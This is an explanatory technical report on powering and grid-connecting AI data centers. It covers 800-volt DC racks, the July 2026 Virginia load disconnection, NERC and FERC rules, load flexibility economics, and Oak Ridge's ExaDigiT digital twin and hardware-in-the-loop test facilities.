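NVIDIA has also borrowed a safety interlock from electric car chargers. An upstream switch stays open, blocking current, until a technician has fully inserted and locked the rack's power connector. When the technician releases the connector, the switch opens before the lock does, so nobody can unplug a live cable.

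Safety rules are less settled. Technicians can touch 48-volt equipment safely and often replace computer trays while the rack is running. At 800 volts they would need more protection, but no dedicated standard covers how to separate the tray's circuits from the rack's supply, according to Lee and colleagues. The industry has not agreed on how to ground the system. Huntington and Tu compare four methods, one of which connects the midpoint between the two conductors to earth through a large resistor. This holds each conductor at about 400 volts from earth and limits the current if someone touches one. The white paper proposes handling the gaps in the rules by using existing certification where possible. The first power rack can already qualify as information technology equipment, but building-wide systems need more work on arc hazards, busways and inspection.

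*NVIDIA outlines 800 VDC power plan for AI factories* (Tarre, 2026) reports that NVIDIA counts more than 80 companies building equipment for the system, but those still developing products can't yet supply a data center. Most solid-state transformers on sale are for lines of about 15,000 volts, while many large AI sites use 34,500 volts. For now, buyers can instead use an ordinary transformer and a large rectifier, both of which industry has long used.

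Solid-state transformers have very little operating history on the grid. North Carolina State's prototype ran on a live 13,200-volt line in Massachusetts for three days in June 2026. It charged an electric vehicle, helped regulate the line and survived at least ten starts and stops, but the site could not supply enough load for a full-power test. Ramadan Elmoudi of the New York Power Authority, which supported the project, told Power Magazine that no standards exist for such transformers and that engineers still need to learn how the devices handle lightning. Idaho National Laboratory rates the technology's readiness at nine out of nine, but mainly because the components have been in use for decades. It also warns of high cost and doubtful long-term reliability.

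NVIDIA has not yet completed a full comparison of cost and reliability. Huntington and Tu list one as future work, with the aim "to establish a compelling business case". Because of that aim, someone who doesn't sell the equipment will need to check the study.

### Oak Ridge's power electronics

Oak Ridge has worked on several of these components. The laboratory says its researcher Prasad Kandula built a solid-state circuit breaker in an earlier program on medium-voltage electronics. Medium-voltage direct current could carry power between the buildings of a large site with less current than an 800-volt system, but it needs breakers that can stop a fault without waiting for the current to reach zero. The laboratory does this work in GRID-C, its grid equipment center.

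Kandula and colleagues have also built converters with gallium nitride, a semiconductor that switches 10 to 20 times faster than silicon and loses less energy. Faster switching allows smaller transformers and other magnetic parts, as in a solid-state transformer. ROHM Semiconductor supplied the gallium nitride parts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *New semiconductor building blocks make power converters smaller, more affordable* presents AI data centers as a future use, with four to eight converters in each server. The laboratory published no efficiency or cost figures with the announcement, so the converters are hard to compare with commercial ones. The announcement does not mention the institute.

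The review by Lee and colleagues appeared in June 2026, four months after the institute's launch. It covers voltage converters, direct-current busways and solid-state transformers, and concludes that solid-state transformers must become more reliable before they can fully replace conventional ones. The power architectures panel at the February workshop included Amperesand, which is running trials of solid-state transformers, and Eaton, which bought a manufacturer of them in 2025. Both companies would benefit from a long, independent test at full power, and so would data center owners, who lack the evidence it would provide.

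## Connecting data centers to the grid

A large AI data center causes three problems for the grid. It needs a lot of power in the grid's busiest hours, its demand can swing within a second, and it may disconnect without warning when the voltage dips. Engineers can mostly fix the swings and disconnections with better equipment and settings, which have little effect on the computing work. Cutting demand in the busiest hours reduces computing time, but doing so for a few dozen hours a year may be enough to connect a site before the utility builds new capacity for it. Oak Ridge's claim that data centers can strengthen the grid is technically plausible, but whether they will depends mainly on what operators get in return.

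### Why supply must match demand

The grid itself stores almost no electricity, so power plants have to produce what customers are using at every moment. Most large generators are heavy machines that spin in step with the grid's alternating current, at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. If customers suddenly use less power, the surplus speeds the machines up and the frequency rises. If they use more, the frequency falls. The initial rate is:

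change in hertz per second = 60·ΔP ÷ (2·H·S)

ΔP is the imbalance in megawatts and S is the combined capacity of the spinning generators. H is how many seconds the energy stored in their motion could supply that full capacity. Suppose 3,000 megawatts of demand vanishes from a grid with 500,000 megawatts of generators and an H of 4 seconds:

60 × 3,000 ÷ (2 × 4 × 500,000) = 0.045 hertz per second

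Automatic controls at power plants start to cut output within seconds, and operators correct the rest over several minutes.

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. Heavy current lowers the voltage along the lines that carry it, so utilities install capacitors nearby to raise the voltage again. When a big customer disconnects, the current falls while the capacitors stay on, and the voltage jumps.

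### Size and swings

The example data center draws 120 megawatts including overhead, and the utility must be able to supply that much even in the busiest hour of the year. Data centers also cluster in particular areas. In northern Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy counts up to 4,248 megawatts of data center load in one area of Loudoun County and 2,186 megawatts in one area of Prince William County.

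Training causes the fastest swings in power use. Thousands of processors calculate together, stop to exchange results, and start again. If their power use falls to 65% of its peak during each pause, the computers in the example swing between drawing 100 and 65 megawatts, perhaps every second or so. Groups of generators on the grid naturally oscillate against each other at roughly 0.1 to 2 cycles per second. A data center whose power use varies at the same rate can make these oscillations larger, much as well-timed pushes make a playground swing go higher.

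The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards. In its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC reported sudden drops in demand and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", too fast for human operators to respond.

### The disconnection of 22 July 2026

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people between Washington and Chicago. The largest recorded disconnection in its territory began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled free from its fitting on a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia. Dominion's preliminary explanation is that badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat.

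The line's protection worked as designed and stopped each short circuit within two or three cycles (at most 0.05 seconds). It also reconnected the line several times, because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This fault didn't, so each reconnection caused another voltage dip. Data centers then began switching to their own backup power.

The slides for Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, report that 2,970 megawatts of load disconnected 24 seconds after the first fault. The voltage then jumped, causing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Demand across PJM fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, and the frequency reached 60.092 hertz. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

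Dominion's two losses add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM's total fell by 3,779. PJM's measurements also show the full drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second loss. Delays in the measurements could explain the difference, but the sequence matters because it is part of the evidence that high voltage caused the second loss.

During the event, sensors recorded disturbances as far away as Chicago, and homes in northern Virginia had flickering lights and noisy air conditioners (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). PJM reported no effect on reliability, but the size of the event is more worrying than its consequences. According to PJM, two earlier disconnections in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts each. NERC's staff told its board that planning studies had not predicted losses like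 these.

### Why data centers disconnect

A widely used industry guideline calls for computing equipment to survive a complete loss of voltage for only 0.02 seconds, but a normal fault can last 0.05 seconds. The site's UPS, or battery backup, therefore has to take over. This is a problem only if the site stays off the grid after the voltage has recovered.

NERC's January 2025 review of the first Virginia event traced the loss of load partly to some data centers' backup systems, which count voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, these systems keep the site on backup power until staff reconnect it by hand. The timing in July 2026 fits this explanation. The line faulted at 7:56:09, again when it was immediately switched back on, and again at 7:56:25 and 7:56:30. The large loss of load came three seconds later. Wharton says only that the cause was probably the sites' "voltage ride-through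 performance", their ability to stay connected during a short disturbance.

Texas has had similar trouble with cryptocurrency mines. A Power Magazine article, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, describes NERC's review of 26 events there between January 2023 and September 2025. The mines' demand fell by 17% to 95% within milliseconds of a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

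Better settings could prevent much of this. A UPS can run the computers from its batteries for a fraction of a second, then return the load to the grid smoothly when the voltage recovers. The computers keep working throughout, so the main drawbacks are engineering time, testing and some extra battery wear. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said wind and solar farms once had the same fault because their owners had set the electronics to disconnect too readily.

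### NERC's alert and the first standards

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its most serious kind of alert. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. They should:

1. Collect detailed data from data centers, including UPS settings and how fast demand can rise or fall.
2. Study how much more of this load an area can take before it becomes unstable.
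3. Review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to a different use, such as from crypto mining to AI training.
4. Test sites before they open, if possible at full load and with the voltage raised and lowered by 10%.
5. Make sure ordinary faults don't disconnect them.
6. Install fault recorders.
7. Set up direct communication with the people who run them.

Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalize them for ignoring the alert's advice. The alert didn't go to data center owners, who had no obligations under NERC's standards.

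The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC and interstate transmission, ordered NERC on 16 July to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The Virginia disconnection came six days after the order.

The first standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC's May draft set lower thresholds of 20 megawatts and 60,000 volts. The example data center would be covered under either version if it connected at high voltage, but many smaller sites would no longer be covered.

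The first standards deal mainly with connection requirements and data for computer models. Minimum ride-through requirements, which would address what went wrong in July, should follow in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM drafted its own in September. *Minimum Voltage Ride-Through Requirements for Large Computational Loads* (PJM, 2026) uses the same size and voltage thresholds as NERC. PJM wants the requirements to cover existing sites too, after a transition period for owners to adjust their settings. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

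### Remedies, from milliseconds to hours

| Remedy | Who acts | How fast | Cost to computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier power use through software | Company running the training job | Milliseconds to seconds | Wasted electricity or slower training |
| Storage in server power supplies | Automatic hardware | Milliseconds | None |
| Batteries | Site's automatic controls | Under a second, lasting minutes to hours | None until they run down |
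| Slowing, pausing or moving jobs | Operator's software, at the utility's request | Seconds to minutes | Later results |
| Planned cuts in peak hours | Operator, under an agreement with the utility | Minutes to a day ahead | Later results, or idle chips |
| Backup generators | Site staff or automatic controls | Seconds to minutes | None, but fuel, pollution and wear |

Software can keep power use steady by filling the pauses in training with useless calculations. In the example, power would stay at 100 megawatts. Without the extra calculations, it would average 82.5 megawatts if the high and low periods are equally long, so filling the pauses takes 21% more electricity. Capping the chips' power also shrinks the swings but slows training.

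Storage wastes much less energy. To hold the grid's supply at 82.5 megawatts when the swing repeats every second, the storage has to provide 17.5 megawatts for half a second, or 8.75 megajoules. A 100-megawatt site needs about 5,500 NVIDIA power supplies. At 1,200 joules each, they would hold about 6.6 megajoules, enough to smooth swings that repeat every three-quarters of a second. Slower swings need batteries or software as well. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) also argues for combining software, chip features and storage.

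To cut a data center's power use for hours, operators can slow or pause jobs. Chips use less energy per calculation at lower speeds, so cutting power by 25% may slow a job by less than 25%. A paused training run can resume from its last saved state. But idle servers still draw power, so pausing every job would not bring the site's demand close to zero.

Backup generators can cover the rest. On 2 July 2026, during a heat wave, PJM warned large customers in parts of Maryland, Virginia and Washington that it might ask them to be ready to switch to backup generators within 15 minutes. PJM never had to use the measure, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization. Most backup generators burn diesel, and their air-quality permits often limit how long they can run, so they are better suited to rare emergencies than to regular use in the utility's plan.

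### How a few dozen hours free capacity

Suppose a utility can reliably supply 10,000 megawatts, and its existing customers use all of that in the busiest hour of the year. The utility can't serve the 120-megawatt data center if the site must always run at full power.

But demand is above 9,880 megawatts for only, say, 40 hours a year. In every other hour the data center fits. During those 40 hours it has to give up whatever the utility lacks, from almost nothing up to the full 120 megawatts. If the average cut is 60 megawatts:

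- Energy given up: 60 megawatts × 40 hours = 2,400 megawatt-hours
- Energy the site would otherwise use: 120 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 1,051,200 megawatt-hours
- Share given up: about 0.23%

The utility avoids building 120 megawatts of capacity for those 40 hours only if the site draws no power from the grid in the worst hour. If the site can cut only 30 megawatts, the utility still has to supply the other 90.

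Dominion's highest peak demand, on 3 July 2026, was 25,192 megawatts. Only eight days in the list of its highest peaks came within 1,000 megawatts of that, all between January 2025 and July 2026. A new 1,000-megawatt load could have avoided pushing demand above the record by cutting its use on those eight days. Half of them were in winter, so cutting use only on hot afternoons would not have been enough.

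In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), of Duke University and elsewhere, made the same calculation for 22 grid areas that cover about 95% of US peak demand. They added a constant new load to each area's hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and reduced that load whenever the total would have exceeded the area's past seasonal peak.

| Share of the new load's energy given up | New load that fits | Average hours with a cut per year | Average length of a cut |
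|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The smallest result, 76 gigawatts, is about the average power that all US data centers would use in 2030 under Berkeley's central forecast. Most cuts would be partial. Cutting 0.25% of a year's energy use is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours, so cuts spread over 85 hours would average about a quarter of the load.

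A utility couldn't use this estimate of unused capacity to approve connections. The researchers did not model the limits of individual power lines, and a line near the data center may be full even when the region has power to spare. Past peaks are also an imperfect guide to what the grid can supply now, because plants retire and break down. The study is still good evidence that the busiest hours are rare enough to make flexibility worthwhile.

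### A trial in Phoenix

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) reports a test of whether real AI computers can make such cuts. The test used 256 graphics processors in a commercial cloud data center in Phoenix, Arizona, and software from the startup Emerald AI. The software sorted jobs by how much delay each could tolerate. When demand on the grid peaked, the software slowed or paused the flexible jobs and protected the others. The cluster used 25% less power for three hours without added batteries or special hardware, and the jobs stayed within their agreed performance limits.

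The trial supports the average cut in the Duke study but not the deepest ones. It was also small, since the 256 processors and their servers probably drew about 0.2 megawatts. The team chose the mix of jobs to represent typical AI work, but a data center full of paying customers might have fewer jobs that can wait. Emerald AI sells the software, so tests by others would strengthen the evidence considerably.

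A much larger project, a 100-megawatt flexible data center in Manassas, Virginia, may come soon. Emerald AI and NVIDIA are working on it, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium*. Google said in March that it could already cut its data centers' demand by more than 1 gigawatt when grids need it.

### Why operators resist

If the example's computers cost $3 billion and last five years, they cost about $68,000 an hour whether they run or not. At $80 per megawatt-hour, the building's electricity costs $9,600 an hour. An operator who shuts down to save on electricity therefore loses about seven times as much in unused equipment, so ordinary discounts for using less power at peak times will rarely be enough to persuade operators to cut back.

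The 40 hours of partial cuts in the example equal 20 hours of full shutdown, or about $1.4 million of lost computing a year. If agreeing to these cuts gets the site connected and running one year sooner, the operator gains 8,760 hours of operation. On these assumptions, the trade is easily worth it for a company with customers and chips already waiting.

Some data center operators can't agree to cut their electricity use when the grid is strained. Many have promised customers near-continuous service, and a landlord who rents out space may have no control over tenants' jobs. Training, which is easier to delay, is also becoming a smaller part of AI's electricity use, and people who send requests to a finished model expect prompt answers. Operators can send some requests to another region, but only if they have spare chips there.

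Participants in a November 2024 workshop that Berkeley Lab held for the Department of Energy also named complex regulation and high costs as barriers, according to the *DOE Data Center Load Flexibility Workshop Summary* (2025). A year later, data center developers and others at an Idaho workshop focused on getting power quickly and on "firm capacity", or power they can always count on, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026). Flexible connections provide power sooner, but some of that power isn't guaranteed.

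### What the February workshop discussed

The grid panel at Oak Ridge's workshop asked how large loads could operate more flexibly and what prevents them from doing so. The Department of Energy's principle was "do no harm," meaning that a new data center should not leave the grid's other users worse off. Oak Ridge hopes for more than this, that data centers will help the grid. A data center that rides through faults, smooths the swings in its power use and pays its costs would meet the department's standard without ever cutting its demand.

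The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, said it has difficulty planning for uncertain loads. A power plant takes years to build, and a developer may change a project's size or abandon it in the meantime. Flexible customers make planning mistakes less harmful because, if the utility has built too little, they can cut their power use for more hours until new capacity is ready.

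The Electric Power Research Institute argued that faster connection is what rewards flexibility, which fits the cost comparison above. The discussion also covered the alternative of staying off the grid with private power plants. This avoids the wait for a connection, but the site has to pay for spare generators and handle its own swings. With only 180 megawatts of generators and the same H of 4 seconds, a sudden 35-megawatt drop would raise the frequency at:

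60 × 35 ÷ (2 × 4 × 180) ≈ 1.5 hertz per second

That is more than 30 times the rate when the large grid lost 3,000 megawatts. An off-grid site needs batteries even more than a connected one does, and no one else can use its spare capacity.

### Federal rules on connecting large loads

Federal regulators are starting to account for flexible sites in the formal process for connecting to the grid. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider new rules for large loads. In December, FERC ordered PJM to write rules for data centers located beside power plants. Those rules take into account that such sites can limit how much power they draw from the grid. In January 2026, FERC approved a special process for very large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States.

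On 18 June FERC voted unanimously to order all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or rewrite their rules for large loads, according to POWER Magazine's *T&D Power Direct*. In its order to PJM, FERC objected that PJM's rules didn't limit how fast demand could change or include ride-through requirements. The orders give each operator guidance but don't impose uniform national rules, as the law firm Willkie explains in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). A company with sites in several regions will probably face different terms in each.

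The June orders don't apply to the Tennessee Valley Authority, Oak Ridge's utility, which belongs to none of the six regions. The TVA will have to work out its terms for flexible connections separately, although NERC's reliability standards will apply to it.

PJM is also preparing to pay large customers that it directs to cut their electricity use, according to POWER Magazine. Payment makes cuts easier to accept, but idle chips are costly, so the payment would have to be high to persuade a data center operator by itself.

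### The industry consortium and Oak Ridge's part

NVIDIA, Google and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance on 16 September 2026 to promote flexible data centers. Another 18 companies back it, including Anthropic and several utilities. The group will first write recommended practices for new sites, including how they should respond to power outages. It also wants common measures of flexibility and more sharing of technical data. Common measures would be especially useful because a "25% cut" means little unless everyone agrees on how much power the site would otherwise have used. But NVIDIA has invested in Emerald AI and both sell flexibility software, so utilities will want someone else to check the results.

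Oak Ridge is well placed to do that. It tests grid management systems on part of its own electrical network, which includes generation, storage and real loads. GRID-C, its grid research center, has a laboratory for protection equipment, where engineers could expose a commercial UPS to the same series of voltage dips as in July and see whether it returns to the grid. Oak Ridge also runs large computers whose operators decide when each job starts. They could measure how much research a power cut delays and publish the results.

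In its launch release, Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote that with "intelligent integration" data centers could change from "stressors" to "contributors to resilience". It cited no trial in which one of its own supercomputers cut its power at a utility's request. Cutting power would be easier at its Frontier supercomputer than at most data centers, because scientists already wait in a queue to use it and the laboratory doesn't lose sales when they wait longer.

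The claim is most convincing for sites with large batteries, which can supply the grid for a few hours while the computers keep running. Sites that only slow their computing jobs can usefully reduce the strain they add to the grid, but they do not strengthen it. A utility can avoid building a power plant only if either kind of site provides its help in nearly every hour it is needed. The Phoenix test showed that one small cluster can respond, but planners now need years of records from large clusters.

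## Digital twins and test facilities

Oak Ridge has a digital twin that calculates Frontier's power draw to within 5% of the measured value, and a grid research center that can connect real equipment of up to about a megawatt to a simulated power system. Both are older than the institute. The institute's purpose is to test computing, cooling, power supply and the grid together, but the laboratory does not seem to have published such a test as of early December 2026. Commercial data centers can probably use what Oak Ridge learns about pumps and power converters, but much less of what it learns about computing jobs.

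### A change that helps the servers and hurts the grid

*EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) simulates a 100-megawatt data center during a voltage disturbance. The servers draw almost 80 megawatts and motors draw about 20. During the disturbance, the servers switch from grid power to the UPS, so the site's grid draw falls to about 20 megawatts. It returns to 100 after the voltage recovers.

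An engineer who tested only the UPS would call this a success, because the servers never lose power. A more sensitive UPS would protect them from even small disturbances, but the grid would lose 80 megawatts more often, and many sites with the same settings could cause another disconnection like the one in Virginia in July. Servers also give off heat while running on batteries, so if the disturbance stops the cooling pumps, the chips soon overheat. Engineers would need to test the servers, pumps, UPS and grid together to find all these problems.

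In the notice of King's appointment, Oak Ridge National Laboratory said the tools for such tests include its ExaDigiT digital twin software and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real equipment to a simulation.

### How ExaDigiT works

Oak Ridge developed ExaDigiT with Hewlett Packard Enterprise. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024) explains how it models Frontier. For each computing job, the software reads the start time, the number of nodes and the processors' power use at 15-second intervals. It also needs the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, which limits how well the cooling towers work.

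The software first calculates the power of each node from its general-purpose processor (CPU) and four graphics processors (GPUs):

node power = CPU + 4 × GPU + 184 watts

The 184 watts are for memory, storage and network cards. A CPU draws 90 watts when idle and 280 at full load, and a GPU draws 88 and 560. The software assumes that power rises in a straight line between those values. In the benchmark that ranks supercomputers, the GPUs are about 79% busy and the CPUs 33%:

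- GPU: 88 + 0.79 × (560 − 88) ≈ 461 watts
- CPU: 90 + 0.33 × (280 − 90) ≈ 153 watts
- Node: 153 + 4 × 461 + 184 ≈ 2,181 watts

Frontier's converters deliver about 94% of the electricity they receive, so each node needs 2,181 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 2,320 watts. The benchmark uses 9,216 nodes, which together draw 21.4 megawatts. Idle nodes, network switches and coolant pumps add almost 1 megawatt.

Users can also invent jobs to test a workload that Frontier has never run. The software then draws the waiting time before each new job at random:

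waiting time = −ln(1 − U) × average waiting time

U is a random number between 0 and 1. With an average wait of 138 seconds, a U of 0.5 gives 96 seconds and a U of 0.9 gives 318. This produces the irregular bursts and gaps of a real queue.

The software then calculates how the cooling plant responds. It assumes that 94.5% of the power ends up as heat in the cooling water, a share the researchers calculated from Frontier's measurements. The cooling model receives one heat value for each of the 25 coolant distribution units. It represents the plant as a network of pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and towers, with equations for how flow, pressure and temperature change in each. A three-dimensional simulation of the water flow would show more detail but take far longer. The model also simulates the controls that determine when another pump or tower starts.

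The cooling model produces 317 values every 15 simulated seconds, including temperatures, flows and pump speeds. The software uses these values to calculate PUE, and at the end of a run it reports total energy, conversion losses, cost and carbon emissions. Replaying a day takes about nine minutes. Staff can view the results on a dashboard or through a headset that displays them on a three-dimensional model of the machine.

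### How closely it matches Frontier

Brewer and colleagues compared the software's power figures with measurements in three conditions:

| Condition | Measured | ExaDigiT | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 7.4 MW | 7.24 MW | 2.1% |
| Benchmark | 21.3 MW | 22.3 MW | 4.7% |
| Peak | 27.4 MW | 28.2 MW | 3.1% |

They tested the cooling model on about 24 hours of data from 7 April 2024, and its simulated PUE stayed within 1.4% of the measured value. At a PUE of 1.05, an error of 1.4% is about 0.015, or nearly a third of the 0.05 that represents overhead. The model is good enough for planning a cooling plant, but an operator could not rely on it to tell whether a new pump setting saved a little energy. The simulated temperature of the water reaching the chips also fluctuated more than the real one.

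These tests check the software's power and cooling models separately. For the cooling test, the researchers used the heat the water had actually removed, not the heat ExaDigiT would have predicted from the jobs. In everyday use, errors in the power model would carry over into the cooling model. Replays start with the measured power of each processor, so they show that the software adds up power and losses correctly. Predicting how much power a new job will use is harder, and Brewer and colleagues wrote that they had much work left to do on it.

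### What if Frontier ran on direct current?

The researchers replayed 183 days of Frontier's operation, from September 2023 to March 2024. The machine drew 16.9 megawatts on average and lost 1.14 megawatts of that in power conversion, which costs about $900,000 a year. They then simulated powering Frontier's racks with 380-volt direct current instead of alternating current. Efficiency rose from 93.3% to 97.3%, which would save $542,000 a year.

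The saving is probably overstated. The grid supplies alternating current, so another rectifier would have to produce the 380 volts elsewhere in the building. The remaining converters alone are about 98% efficient, so the 97.3% seems to leave out that rectifier. If the rectifier lost 1.5% of the power, more than a third of the saving would disappear.

Two other results look wrong. The study gives an 8.2% cut in carbon emissions, but using 4% less electricity from the same grid should cut them by about 4%. The emissions formula divides by the converters' efficiency even though the power figure already includes their losses, which would roughly double the calculated cut. ExaDigiT also makes it cheap and safe to test operating changes, such as switching off some rectifiers when the load is low so that the others run more efficiently. In the test, this improved efficiency by 0.1%, which the researchers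 valued at $120,000 a year. But if losing 6.74% of the power costs $900,000, then 0.1% is worth about $13,000.

### Extensions, and the missing grid model

The 2024 version of ExaDigiT could replay Frontier's recorded jobs but not reorder them. *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies* (Maiterth, Dey and colleagues, 2025) adds a scheduler that can. An operator could use it to see how running small jobs first, or rewarding users who save energy, would affect power and cooling. The paper also adds public data from four other supercomputers: Fugaku in Japan, Marconi100 in Italy, Adastra in France and Lassen in California. Frontier's job data are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the main tests of ExaDigiT's accuracy.

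*Trace Replay Simulation of MIT SuperCloud for Studying Optimal Sustainability Policies* (2025) describes work on another dataset, with power readings every 0.1 seconds instead of every 15 seconds. The researchers want to use it to train AI to schedule jobs. They present ExaDigiT as a way to support projects like DCFlex, the Electric Power Research Institute's program on flexible data centers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has built digital twins of supercomputers in Finland, France and Australia, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. ExaDigiT won an R&D 100 Award in 2025. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes a separate twin of Frontier's cooling system, which its developers used to look for better settings.

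According to the notice of King's appointment, ExaDigiT can model interactions between computing, energy systems and the grid. The published versions cover computing, cooling and power conversion inside the machine, and Oak Ridge does not seem to have published a version connected to a grid model. Connecting the two programs would not be enough to model grid faults, because ExaDigiT calculates power once a second, mostly from 15-second readings, and a fault can be over in 0.05 seconds. The software could not reproduce what happened in Virginia, though it could show how delaying jobs for an hour would help a utility.

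*OpenG2G* (2026) presents open software that simulates a data center, a grid and a controller together, each of which can run at its own time step, such as 0.1 seconds. The controller can, for example, respond to low voltage on the grid by changing how the data center runs its AI models. In their Oak Ridge review, Lee and colleagues describe digital twins that include power converters as an emerging field with several unsolved problems. Wojda worked on both that review and ExaDigiT, so the laboratory has people who know both subjects.

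### How hardware-in-the-loop testing works

A simulation of a power converter can only be as accurate as the engineer's knowledge of the converter, and manufacturers usually keep their control software secret. Hardware-in-the-loop testing avoids this problem by using the real device and simulating only its surroundings.

*Consideration of Control-Loop Interaction in Transient Stability of Grid-Following Inverters* (2026) describes a typical setup, though not one at Oak Ridge. The researchers used a real controller, the small computer that operates a converter's switches. They simulated the converter itself, rated at about 1 megawatt, and the grid. The same method works for a data center's rectifier:

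1. The simulator calculates the voltage and current where the converter meets the grid.
2. It sends these values to the controller as small electrical signals, like those from real sensors.
3. The controller decides when to open and close each of the converter's switches.
4. The simulator reads these commands and calculates how the converter and grid respond.
5. After many repetitions, the engineers make the simulated grid voltage drop and watch what the controller does.

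Each step in the researchers' simulator takes 200 nanoseconds, so simulating a 0.05-second fault takes 250,000 steps. The steps have to be short because the converters switch quickly. A converter that switches 20,000 times a second completes a cycle every 50 microseconds, or 250 steps.

If the grid voltage falls by half, a rectifier supplying 100 kilowatts would have to draw twice the current to keep delivering the same power, which could destroy its switches. A good controller limits the current to, say, 120% of normal. The rectifier then delivers 0.5 × 1.2 = 60% of its usual power, and batteries supply the other 40 kilowatts. When the voltage recovers, the controller has to return to full power smoothly, but a bad one disconnects and stays off. Engineers can simulate the fault hundreds of times with different settings without risking expensive equipment.

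This test can't find a part that overheats, because the converter exists only in software. To find such a part, engineers connect a real converter to a grid simulator, which *Grid Simulation and Power Hardware-in-the-Loop*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, describes as a programmable power supply. The power supply produces the voltages that the simulation calculates, and sensors send the converter's current readings back to the simulation. If the converter draws more current, the simulated grid's voltage falls further, as a real grid's would. A test that only plays back a recorded voltage dip misses this effect. *Benchmark Study of Transient Stability during Power-Hardware-in-the-Loop* (2025) used the method on solar inverters from four manufacturers and concluded that it gives more realistic results than conventional tests. The method's main limits are the size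 of the power supply and small delays in the loop, which can make the test itself unstable.

### What GRID-C and the campus can test

Oak Ridge does its hardware-in-the-loop work at GRID-C, the Grid Research Innovation and Development Center. The center has more than a dozen laboratories and over 75 staff, and companies can use it through fast-track agreements, according to ORNL's *Transforming the Future of Grid Research*. Most of the sizes below come from *Grid Research Innovation and Development Center*, a slide deck by the center's director, Chinthavali (2025), and from ORNL's *Medium Voltage Lab*.

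| Facility | What it can test | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed AC and DC test bed | Batteries, converters and building equipment at 18 connection points | 1 MW |
| Medium-voltage lab | Converters that connect directly to distribution lines; direct-current breakers | Up to 13,800 volts; 1 MW transformer |
| Real-time simulation lab | Controllers and protective relays facing a simulated grid | 6 simulators, 32 controllers |
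| Campus microgrid | Grid controls with a real battery, solar panels and building loads | 30 kW battery, 12 kW solar |
| Thermal energy network | Reuse of Frontier's heat in nearby buildings | 8–28 MW of heat available; no published test capacity |

A megawatt is enough to test most individual devices. It would power ten of the 100-kilowatt racks in our example, or 1% of the computers in the building. The limit is lower for 800-volt equipment because the mixed test bed's direct-current line carries at most 600 amperes. At 800 volts, that is 480 kilowatts, less than the full output of one NVIDIA power rack. The medium-voltage lab can supply a megawatt, but the equipment it lists for absorbing power can take only 50 kilowatts. A full-power test there would have to send the electricity somewhere else, such as back to the supply.

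The campus microgrid, a section at the edge of the laboratory's network, is smaller still. Its Viridi battery stores 150 kilowatt-hours but delivers 30 kilowatts, less than a third of what one example rack needs. This may be the battery that Proctor reported on in July, although Chinthavali's slides had already included it the previous October.

The microgrid's advantage is that it exposes its equipment to the disturbances of a real grid. Steven Campbell, who leads the technical work there, said in ORNL's *Power grid testing boosts distribution innovations to utility scale* that engineers who only imitate equipment in a lab may miss "a characteristic of the system you didn't expect". One of the first technologies being tested there is a control system that groups batteries, solar panels and loads into "hubs", so that a utility can manage five hubs instead of 50 devices. GRID-C works with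 utilities on larger trials. Chinthavali's slides show six battery systems of 1.92 megawatts each at two sites run by EPB, the electric utility in Chattanooga.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory also listed "thermal energy networks" among its test beds in its launch release, but did not give their size. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Frontier's cooling system has a branch for recovering waste heat. The Carrier heat pump in their study delivers about a megawatt, so testing one would use only a small part of the available heat.

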